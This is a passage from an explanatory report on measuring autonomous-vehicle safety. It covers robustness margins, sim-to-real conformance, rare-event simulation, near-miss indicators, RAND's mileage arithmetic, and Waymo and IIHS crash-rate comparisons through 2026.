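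Dietterich also suggests two repairs that an AI system could safely make to itself, which are adding a new hazard to its route planner's map and preparing data for retraining. Both are modest. A new hazard region mostly makes the car avoid a place, though it may send more traffic elsewhere, and new training data doesn't affect driving until someone retrains the model and releases it. A repair that lets a car move when it would otherwise have waited deserves much more suspicion.

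Frequent updates limit how much driving evidence each software version can accumulate. If a fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week and gets new software every four weeks, no version records more than 8,000 encounters. Even if no car broke the law, those encounters alone could not show that a version's violation rate was below about one in 2,700. A developer can ease the problem by releasing urgent safety fixes immediately and saving other changes for less frequent updates, so that each version drives long enough to build its own record.

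## Measuring the gap before harm occurs

A developer who releases new software every few weeks cannot wait for each version to fail before judging it. Counting failures also discards most of the data, because a run that barely passes counts the same as one that passes easily. If engineers instead measure the margin by which each run passed and compare it with the margin expected from the design, they get evidence even from runs without failures.

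### From a written rule to a margin

Engineers can measure compliance only if a requirement names a quantity. In *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, Esen and Liao (2023) start from the goal that a self-parking car never hits a pedestrian while moving, and derive requirements for the parts of the system from it. For example, the car must not stray more than a set distance from its planned path, and it must brake at 7 m/s² or harder if it detects a pedestrian within a set distance and a collision is less than a set time away. The published requirements use symbols for most of these limits, so a developer still has to choose the numbers.

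Temporal logic turns such a requirement into a formula that a computer can check against a recording. It extends ordinary logic with operators for time, mainly "always", "eventually" and "until". A common version, signal temporal logic, works on continuously changing quantities such as speed and allows time limits, as in "always, for the next 10 seconds".

The formula also gives each run a robustness score, which is the margin by which the run meets or breaks the rule. The score is positive if the run meets the rule and negative if it breaks it. If the rule is always to stay more than 2 metres from a cyclist, the score is

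ρ = minimum over the run of (d(t) − 2)

where d(t) is the distance to the cyclist in metres at time t. "Always" takes the minimum because one bad moment breaks the rule. "Eventually" takes the maximum, as *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) sets out, because one good moment is enough.

Suppose a model predicts that the car will come no closer than 2.6 metres to the cyclist, but in a road test it comes as close as 2.2 metres. Both results meet the 2-metre rule, so a pass-or-fail record shows no difference. But the margin in the test is 0.2 metres instead of the predicted 0.6. If the real car also comes 0.4 metres closer than predicted on other streets, it will break the rule wherever the model predicts less than 2.4 metres.

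The score doesn't reflect how long a margin lasts, so a car that stays 2.2 metres from the cyclist for half a minute scores the same as one that is that close for only an instant. If a rule combines a distance with a deadline, the score is the smaller of the two margins, so someone has to decide how many metres count as equal to one second.

### Conformance and the transfer of a guarantee

Engineers can use a model's margin as evidence about how the real car will behave on the road only if they know how far the car can differ from the model. Conformance is a measured bound on that difference. Engineers run the model and the real system under the same conditions, record the same quantity from both, and take the largest difference at any moment. If that difference never exceeds ε, the two conform within ε.

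A guarantee can then transfer from one to the other. If the real distance to the cyclist is always within ε of the modelled distance, the closest real distance is at most ε less than the closest modelled one. Therefore

real margin ≥ model margin − ε

and if the model's margin exceeds ε, the real car also meets the rule. With ε at 0.5 metres, the predicted margin of 0.6 leaves at least 0.1. With ε at 0.7, the model proves nothing about the real car, although the car may still be safe. The road test in the example already rules out any ε below 0.4.

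Real runs vary, so engineers can rarely find a bound on the difference between the model and the real system that always holds. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the difference stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If the model keeps a margin of at least c with probability 1 − δ′, the real system keeps a margin of at least c − ε with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. For example, if both starting probabilities are 95 per cent, the real system keeps that margin with probability at least 90 per cent.

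To find ε, Qin and colleagues apply conformal prediction to the differences from a set of paired runs. For a simple mathematical model of a car, with δ set at 5 per cent, 50 pairs gave a bound of 0.78 and 3,000 pairs gave 0.71. Of 1,000 new pairs, 98.7 per cent stayed within the 0.78 bound and 95.2 per cent within the 0.71 bound.

This limits what a developer can prove by simulation. Billions of simulated trips can make δ′ tiny, but making δ tiny requires an enormous number of real runs, as with any conformal bound.

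The transfer result also has conditions that are easy to break. The bound must limit the worst difference, because an average difference of 10 centimetres could hide a one-metre difference that lasts half a second. It must also apply to the quantity that the rule uses, because comparing only the car's position does not show whether real cyclists swerve more than modelled ones. Finally, the score must change gradually as the run changes, so a yes-or-no record of crashes does not qualify.

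The bound holds only for the mix of situations that supplied the pairs. Qin and colleagues define a stricter version that covers every input in a stated set, but estimating it requires testing a grid of inputs and limiting how fast the difference can change between them. They also suggest comparing an old version of a system with a modified one. The measured difference would replace a weak premise in the argument that evidence from before an update still applies afterward. But paired runs that included no school bus would not have revealed Waymo's August fault.

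A single bound for all situations can be needlessly strict, since a model may be accurate on a straight road and poor in a sharp turn. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) let the bound vary with the machine's state and the command it receives. They first tested an earlier controller that used such a bound but ignored randomness. With that controller, a small wheeled robot hit an obstacle 44 times in 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point. Their method allows for randomness, but it measures the gap between a set of equations and a simulator. They assume that the simulator is close to reality, and a safety assessor would most want to test that assumption.

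### Simulated failures on a real track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a detailed digital copy of a test site in Concord, California, and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The car used the open-source driving software Apollo. Its centre always had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre.

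The team varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2 per cent broke the rule. The team picked seven to repeat with a real car and a motorised dummy: two failures (F), three passes close to failures (M) and two passes among other passes (S). Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and around 25 runs took another half-day.

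| Test | Margin in simulation (m) | Track runs | Runs that broke the rule | Margins on the track (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.27 | 4 | 2 | −0.44 to 3.69 |
| F2 | −0.59 | 4 | 3 | −0.92 to 0.74 |
| M1 | 1.55 | 2 | 0 | 4.70 to 5.39 |
| M2 | 2.28 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 to 11.88 |
| M3 | 3.35 | 3 | 1 | −0.56 to 3.86 |
| S1 | 2.95 | 3 | 0 | 0.29 to 6.00 |
| S2 | 3.45 | 2 | 0 | 3.86 to 6.50 |

Simulation and track agreed in 5 of 8 runs of the unsafe tests (62.5 per cent) and 14 of 15 runs of the safe ones (93.3 per cent). If the simulator's results had been unrelated to the track results, a split this uneven would have had a less than 1 per cent chance of occurring, assuming the runs were independent. The simulator was therefore a good guide to where the team should look for failures.

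It was much worse at certifying safety. One unsafe run in 15 is compatible with a true rate of unsafe runs as high as 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The size of the margin was also unreliable. In test M3, the simulated car had 3.35 metres to spare, but one real run was a very near miss.

Fremont and colleagues then fed the conditions recorded in four track runs back into the simulator, five times each. They compared the simulated and real paths of the car using a measure that counts a metre of displacement or a second of delay as 1. The paths differed by 5 to 11 on average. No simulated margin in the table exceeds 3.45, so the transfer result could not have been used to certify any of the seven tests. The team also concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to yield guarantees about the real car.

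Part of the difference came from the track equipment, since someone had to start the dummy by hand. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight slope badly. Even the five repeat simulations differed from each other by 1 to 4 on the same measure. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

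### What later experiments found

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) examined which part of a simulation causes the disagreement. It compared a small-scale car's drives around indoor tracks with obstacles to the same drives in pure simulation and in two hybrid set-ups. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car moves but its software receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows the share of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

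| | Real world | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules, hard layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, hard layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

Simulation missed every failure of the modular system and produced false failures for the single network. When the team gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so its real failures came from perception. The single network was trained on real camera images, which probably explains why it failed on simulated ones and drove well in mixed reality.

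The numbers are small, and the experiment used a toy-sized car in a laboratory, without rain or traffic. On an easy layout, all four methods agreed because none produced a failure. The experiment still gives developers a reason to put real sensor data into the loop before spending money on a better tyre model.

Most research does not check whether simulated and real tests give the same result. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and found that 76 per cent tried to reduce the gap, most often by making scenes, road users or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 reported more than one of four types of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. More realistic images are useful only if they change what the car does, which a study cannot establish by measuring the images alone.

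### Correcting a simulator's average

A developer can also accept that the simulator is wrong and measure by how much. The method needs a small number of paired runs, each driven once in reality and once in simulation, and a large number of extra simulated runs:

estimate = simulated average + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

If the simulated car passes cyclists at 3.0 metres on average, and the real car passes 0.4 metres closer in paired runs, the estimate of the real car's average passing distance is 2.6 metres. The real runs are needed only to measure the 0.4-metre correction. If the simulator's error is nearly the same every time, a few pairs are enough, even if passing distance varies widely from street to street.

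*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at NVIDIA of a refined version that weights the simulated results by how well they correlate with the real ones. The researchers took 138 real drives through intersections, reconstructed each in a simulator, and added 781 more simulated drives. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995. Using the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9 per cent, a level of precision that would have required 807 real drives without them.

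The gain from simulation depends on how closely simulated results correlate with real ones. For a four-legged robot's error in following speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07, and simulation saved no real tests. After Luo and colleagues trained a network to predict the real error from the simulated one, the correlation rose to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6 per cent. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that a closely related method saved 20 to 25 per cent of the real trials on robot arms, but that in one case the gap was too large for simulation to help.

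These methods estimate averages, and a car that keeps a comfortable distance on average can still hit someone. Suppose that in all 138 pairs, simulation and reality agreed that no collision occurred. By the 3/n rule, they could still disagree in as many as one drive in 46, which is far too loose a bound for a safety claim. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover rare, severe outcomes. The method also assumes that the drives are a random sample of normal use, but developers tend to collect the interesting ones.

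### Making rare events common

Suppose, using invented figures, that another vehicle cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and that a robotaxi crashes in one of every 100 such cut-ins. The robotaxi then crashes once in a million encounters. To estimate that rate with a standard error of about 10 per cent, a developer needs about 100 simulated crashes, which would take about 100 million simulated encounters.

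Rare-event simulation generates the dangerous situation far more often than it naturally occurs and then reweights the results, as in Dietterich's runway example. If the simulator generates a cut-in in one encounter in ten, 100,000 encounters contain about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Because cut-ins are 1,000 times more common than they should be, each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is therefore 0.1 crashes in 100,000 encounters, or one in a million, and it takes a thousandth of the work.

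Dangerous situations are hard to find because every vehicle in a scene can do something different at every moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to find these situations. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the algorithm learned mainly from critical ones. They tested a real automated car among virtual vehicles on highway and urban test tracks, and reported that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

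That figure measures efficiency, but the estimated crash rate is still only as accurate as the assumed frequencies. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model assumes, the real crash rate in the example is three times the estimate, and further simulation makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. Badithela and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier use of the technique in self-driving, and in 2025 they still regarded real trials as the standard.

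A search can also undersample a hazard. If it generates fallen ladders a tenth as often as they occur in real traffic, to make room for cut-ins, each ladder crash has to count as ten. Most batches of tests will then contain no ladder crash and give too low an estimate, while an occasional batch will contain one and give an estimate that is far too high. The estimate leaves out any hazard that the simulator never generates.

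A developer can check the method on events that happen often enough on the road to measure, such as near misses. The developer would use the simulator to predict the rate of near misses in a new district, record the prediction, and then compare it with the rate observed in the first few months of driving there. A large disagreement would be a good reason not to trust the predicted crash rate, though agreement would not prove that the crash rate is right.

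### Near misses and other leading indicators

A leading indicator is a measurement that should change before harm occurs. For a driverless car, common candidates are near misses, hard braking and broken traffic rules. Waymo's school bus violations were a leading indicator because they revealed a fault before any child was hurt.

Indicators are useful because they are common. Suppose a fleet has one crash in a million trips and one near miss in 1,000, and an update doubles both rates. After 20,000 trips, the developer would expect about 40 near misses instead of 20, and the chance of a count that high at the old rate is less than 1 in 10,000. The expected number of crashes would rise from 0.02 to 0.04, too small a change to detect.

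Developers can learn from comparing the number of hard stops with a prediction as well as with last month's number. If the design predicts 20 hard stops in 10,000 kilometres and the fleet makes 50, the model of the car or of the traffic is wrong, even if nobody is hurt. A count of five should also worry the developer, because the car may be failing to notice things it should brake for. Robustness scores can be used the same way. If cars typically keep 0.6 metres more than the required 2 metres from cyclists, and that margin shrinks to 0.2 metres, the fleet has a problem even if no car has yet broken the rule.

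The main objection is that an indicator can improve while harm does not. If every crash begins as a near miss,

crash rate = near-miss rate × P(crash, given a near miss)

Suppose version 1 of the software has 10 near misses in 10,000 trips, and one in 1,000 near misses ends in a crash. Version 2 has only five near misses in the same number of trips, but it reacts later, so one in 250 of them ends in a crash. Version 2 therefore has half as many near misses but twice as many crashes, two per million trips instead of one.

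Some crashes also happen without any warning sign. A car that never registers a pedestrian does not brake hard, and Uber's car in Tempe did not brake hard either. Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking would have reduced the number of hard stops while making the car more dangerous. Any indicator that a company uses as a target encourages changes like this, whether or not anyone intends them.

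In their track runs, Fremont and colleagues recorded the shortest time to collision, which is roughly the distance to the pedestrian dummy divided by the car's closing speed. A threshold of 1.5 seconds would have flagged six runs, five of which broke the distance rule. It would have missed the only run in which the car hit the dummy, where the shortest time was 2.1 seconds, probably because the car was inching forward. A threshold of 2.5 seconds would have caught the collision, but that is clear only in hindsight.

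The robustness score ranked the runs imperfectly too. The run with a collision scored −0.44, while two runs without one scored worse, at −0.56 and −0.92. The team measured the distance between centres, but the car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side is only 0.95 metres away. The same distance can therefore mean contact at the front or more than a metre of space at the side.

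### Testing the link to harm

To test whether an indicator such as near misses predicts harm, a developer should fix its definition and threshold first, then check it against later crashes. The developer should compare two software versions on the same streets over the same months and see whether the version with fewer near misses also has fewer crashes. Comparing cities is not enough because busy streets produce more near misses and more crashes whatever the software does, so the two can rise and fall together even if reducing one would not reduce the other.

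Comparing two versions by their crashes takes a lot of driving. If one version had 40 crashes and the other 20 over the same distance, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But if the worse version crashed once in a million trips, it would need about 40 million trips to have 40 crashes, and most versions are replaced long before that. Minor collisions provide enough data sooner, but a developer then has to show that they predict serious ones, since a car that scrapes fewer bollards may be no better at avoiding pedestrians.

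Engineers can check an indicator more quickly, and without putting anyone at risk, by introducing faults deliberately. In simulation or on a track with dummies, they can delay the brakes by half a second or hide some pedestrians from the detector, then see whether the indicator gets worse as collisions increase. If hard braking becomes less frequent when the detector misses people, a falling count doesn't necessarily mean the car is safer. An update that changes how the car brakes can alter the relationship between the indicator and collisions, so engineers need to repeat the check on the new version.

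## Measuring harm on the road

The number of crashes that hurt people, per mile driven, is the most direct measure of a fleet's safety because it counts harm itself, while near misses are useful only if they predict harm. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before their number is informative.

### How many miles would be enough

People in the United States drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. In 2013, 32,719 people died on the country's roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

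At 95 per cent confidence, the 3/n rule gives the answer:

n ≈ 3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

A single death raises the number of miles required. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, there is a 5 per cent chance of seeing zero or one death when 4.74 are expected. The fleet would then need to drive 4.74/0.0000000109, or about 435 million, miles. Showing that autonomous cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers takes far more driving, because the two death rates are so close. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles.

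Injuries are much easier to measure. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles of human driving, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that an autonomous vehicle matches that rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. Fleets have since become much larger. In March 2026, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, its cars would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But they are driving these miles after release, with members of the public in the cars and on the streets around them.

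### Rates beyond the reach of testing

The usual baseline for safety-critical systems, taken as one failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), is far stricter. By the same rule, showing that a system meets it requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 3,000 cars driving day and night 114 years. At 25 miles per hour, the 2013 death rate for human driving equals about 270 deaths per billion hours, so a car could be much safer than a human driver and still not meet the baseline.

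Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers cannot easily get around this. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered backing up one program with another. Suppose each program fails in one hour out of 30,000, a rate that a developer could support with about 90,000 hours of failure-free testing. If the programs fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But to check that they are independent, the developer would have to run them together long enough to see whether joint failures are more common than predicted. That would take billions of hours of testing, which the second program was meant to avoid.

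Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a clean record should lead someone to believe. Take an assessor who starts with no view about the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another 10,000. After a short test, an assessor can be confident about a billion hours of operation only if they were already nearly confident before it, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good development practice or other available evidence could justify such confidence. Both papers conclude that tests cannot establish that a system is this safe, but neither shows that any system is unsafe.

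### Waymo's record to June 2026

Comparing a fleet with human drivers is a much smaller task, and Waymo has now driven enough miles to attempt it for injuries. Its latest figures, announced on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The table gives the rates from Waymo's safety data page and approximate counts derived from its percentages.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at benchmark |
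|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 | 1,024 |

The rate of 0.01 is too heavily rounded to give a count, but two other figures do. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts and a reduction of 94.82 per cent. If B is the expected number and W the actual one,

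B − W = 55 and W = 0.0518 × B

which gives B ≈ 58 and W ≈ 3. (Multiplying the rounded benchmark of 0.21 by the mileage gives 57.) The percentages for each city fit this result, with two serious crashes in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none elsewhere. Waymo also offers a downloadable file of crash counts, against which anyone can check this reconstruction.

The true rate is uncertain because there were only three serious crashes. A 95 per cent Poisson interval for the expected count runs from 0.62, at which three or more crashes would occur 2.5 per cent of the time, to 8.77, at which three or fewer would be equally rare. Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives a range of 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. Even the top of the range is less than a sixth of the benchmark.

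The count may rise, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report and marks it "unknown" until then. The count would have to be missing about 40 serious crashes for the interval to reach the benchmark.

Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault and classifies it by the worst injury to anyone involved. On 26 July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian was seriously injured, so this could count as a serious-injury crash for Waymo, even though the other car hit the pedestrian before it struck the Waymo. On 16 November, police in Phoenix were investigating a crash involving two Waymos that left one person with life-threatening injuries, according to Wong (2026), *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix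 injures 3*. That crash could count twice, because the rate is based on the number of vehicles in crashes.

Both happened after the June figures and could double the count from three to six. Waymo had probably driven roughly 350 million miles by then, so six crashes would still put its rate at about a twelfth of the benchmark. A few more crashes can greatly change a percentage based on three, but they are much less likely to change the conclusion that the rate is well below the benchmark.

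### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The human figure requires more judgement than the Waymo one, because nobody records every mile ordinary drivers travel or every crash they have. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's researchers, uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven for the counties where Waymo operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. The researchers then make three choices that affect the result.

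When two human drivers collide, the benchmark counts two crashed vehicles. Waymo's rate also counts each of its cars in a crash, so the units match. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure would make its cars look much worse than they are.

**Unreported crashes.** Federal researchers estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo therefore divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 per cent. It does not correct the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags. If some of those crashes also go unreported, those rates are too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

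**Location.** Robotaxis do much of their driving in dense districts, where people crash more often. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there:

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in cell) × (human crash rate in cell)

Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do 20 per cent of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. If Waymo does half of its driving downtown, its crash rate should be compared with 4.0, the average human drivers would have with that mix. When Waymo began adjusting its benchmarks for where its cars drive in 2024, they rose by 18 to 29 per cent, according to release notes from Waymo (2025).

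The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. It includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, since Waymo wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are.

### The insurers' study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Because those reports include scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, the three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

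After they removed duplicates and incidents that did not qualify, 736 crashes remained. They judged that 80 were worth reporting to the police and 79 might be. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. The table compares those 64 with human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
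|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result is too uncertain to show whether Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. They had two crashes in about half a million miles, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Their true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. In San Francisco, the interval only just excludes the human rate.

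The method's main weakness is that it relies on opinion. As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68 per cent of the crashes they had called reportable and 16 per cent of those they had not. They also counted every "maybe" against Waymo. Without those cases, 25 crashes would remain and the reduction would be 88 per cent.

Results for some kinds of crash are weaker. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front only twice, a rate 91 per cent below the human one, but their rate of collisions with cyclists was 19 per cent above the human rate. The cyclist figure is based on only three crashes and is compatible with anything from a 62 per cent reduction to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo's much larger dataset includes 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark.

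IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and other companies do not volunteer theirs, according to the institute's news release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 41 reportable or possibly reportable crashes in driverless operation. That would be about the human rate if its cars had driven 10 million miles, but about a quarter of the human rate if they had driven 40 million. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation.

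### Why the results differ

Waymo's headline figure of 95 per cent is for serious injuries, while the IIHS figure of 68 per cent includes minor damage such as dented doors. For crashes with any injury, the two sources' percentages seem to agree closely, but the rates behind them are very different.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's figures, all cities | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
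| IIHS figures, all cities | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo's figures, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| IIHS figures, San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |

Waymo reports a higher injury rate for its cars than IIHS does because it counts any alleged injury. IIHS tended to leave out a crash if a person complained of pain but then left the scene. Waymo also raises the rate for human drivers by 47 per cent to account for unreported injuries, while IIHS makes no such adjustment.

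That correction does not fully explain the gap in San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is more than five times the IIHS figure. Removing it lowers the benchmark from 6.71 to about 4.6, which is still 3.6 times the IIHS figure. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate during the study, whereas Waymo weights the human rate towards the streets its cars use most. The periods also differ, since the IIHS data stop at the end of 2024.

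Waymo's approach seems better suited to judging its cars on the streets where they drive, but the estimated benefit depends heavily on using that approach. Raising the IIHS human rate for San Francisco by 47 per cent to allow for unreported injuries gives 1.87. Against that figure, Waymo's rate of 0.67 is a reduction of 64 per cent instead of 90 per cent.

This also affects Waymo's statement that at least 841 people avoided injuries. The 841 is the benchmark minus the actual count, so it is only as certain as the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported injuries, it would be about 510, although leaving out the correction would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report nearly everything.

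Both analyses depend on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. IIHS decided for itself which crashes to count, so the agreement between the analyses supports Waymo's claim, but it does not verify the underlying records.

### What the data show about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At least one person has died in a crash involving one of its driverless cars. On 19 January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit a group of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, and killed a 27-year-old man, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*.

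Waymo was not at fault in that crash, but the death still counts because human death rates also include crashes in which the driver was not at fault. Waymo's cars have driven nearly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths. With one death, they would need 435 million miles to reach the same conclusion.

That test is somewhat harsh, since it compares deaths per mile for all traffic with deaths in any crash that involves the fleet. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in the study areas were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles to the end of 2024. At the human rate, a fleet driving that far would average about one fatal crash and would have none a third of the time, so Waymo's record was very weak evidence.

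At the human rate, Waymo would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If that were its true rate, it would have a 2 per cent chance of at most one fatal crash, a 6 per cent chance of at most two, and a 15 per cent chance of at most three. Its count of serious crashes includes deaths, so it can have had at most three fatal crashes, apart from cases still marked "unknown". The evidence points towards fewer deaths than human drivers cause, but whether it meets the usual standard of proof depends on one or two crashes.

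### From a past record to present safety

People often cite these figures to show that Waymo's cars are safe now. The argument needs more than a low crash rate:

- Waymo's cars had fewer harmful crashes per mile than human drivers.
- The comparison is fair.
- The software and the places are much the same now as in the record.
- The crashes counted include the harms that matter.
- Therefore the cars are now safer than human drivers in the ways that matter.

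Even if the argument succeeds, beating the average human driver may not be enough.

The human benchmark for serious injuries would have to be more than six times too high for the true human rate to fall to the top of Waymo's interval. None of the known problems with the benchmark seems that large, and some of them make human drivers look better by comparison. For example, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher, a benchmark that ignores the time of day understates the human crash rate they should be compared with.

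A better objection is that many Waymos are empty when they crash, so nobody inside can be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty, and only 6 of those crashes involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with people in the car. If the empty cars had carried passengers and their crashes had caused injuries at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21. Applying the same increase to Waymo's current figures would lower the reduction in injury crashes from 82 to about 75 per cent. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes are also down by 82 per cent.

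Crash rates also depend on how other people drive. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other people. The crash rate is therefore a poor measure of how often the software makes a mistake. Comparing it with the rate for human drivers can still be fair, because careful human drivers get hit too.

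The premise that the software and the places where it drives stay unchanged is false if taken literally. RAND's calculation assumes an unchanging system used in an unchanging way, as Strigini points out in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine driving by every version of its software since driverless service began. The crash data end on 30 June 2026, a day after Waymo finished the fleet-wide recall update it reported to NHTSA, so they include very little driving by the updated version.

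Waymo defends pooling by arguing that most of its miles are recent and that splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. The recent figures do not suggest that its cars are getting worse. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the cars had covered more than 220 million miles, with 45 fewer serious crashes and 707 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicted. These figures imply 3 serious crashes and about 155 injury crashes by March. The next three months therefore added no serious crashes and about 28 injury crashes in some 50 million miles, or roughly 0.55 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for the whole record.

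An assessor can also use injury crashes to judge a single version. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers 16 million in four weeks. Over that distance it would have about 11 injury crashes at Waymo's overall rate and about 60 at the benchmark rate, so a version as bad as the average human driver would be obvious within a month. Serious injuries are far less useful in that time. At the benchmark rate the fleet would have only three or four, and a version with five times Waymo's usual rate would probably have none or one.

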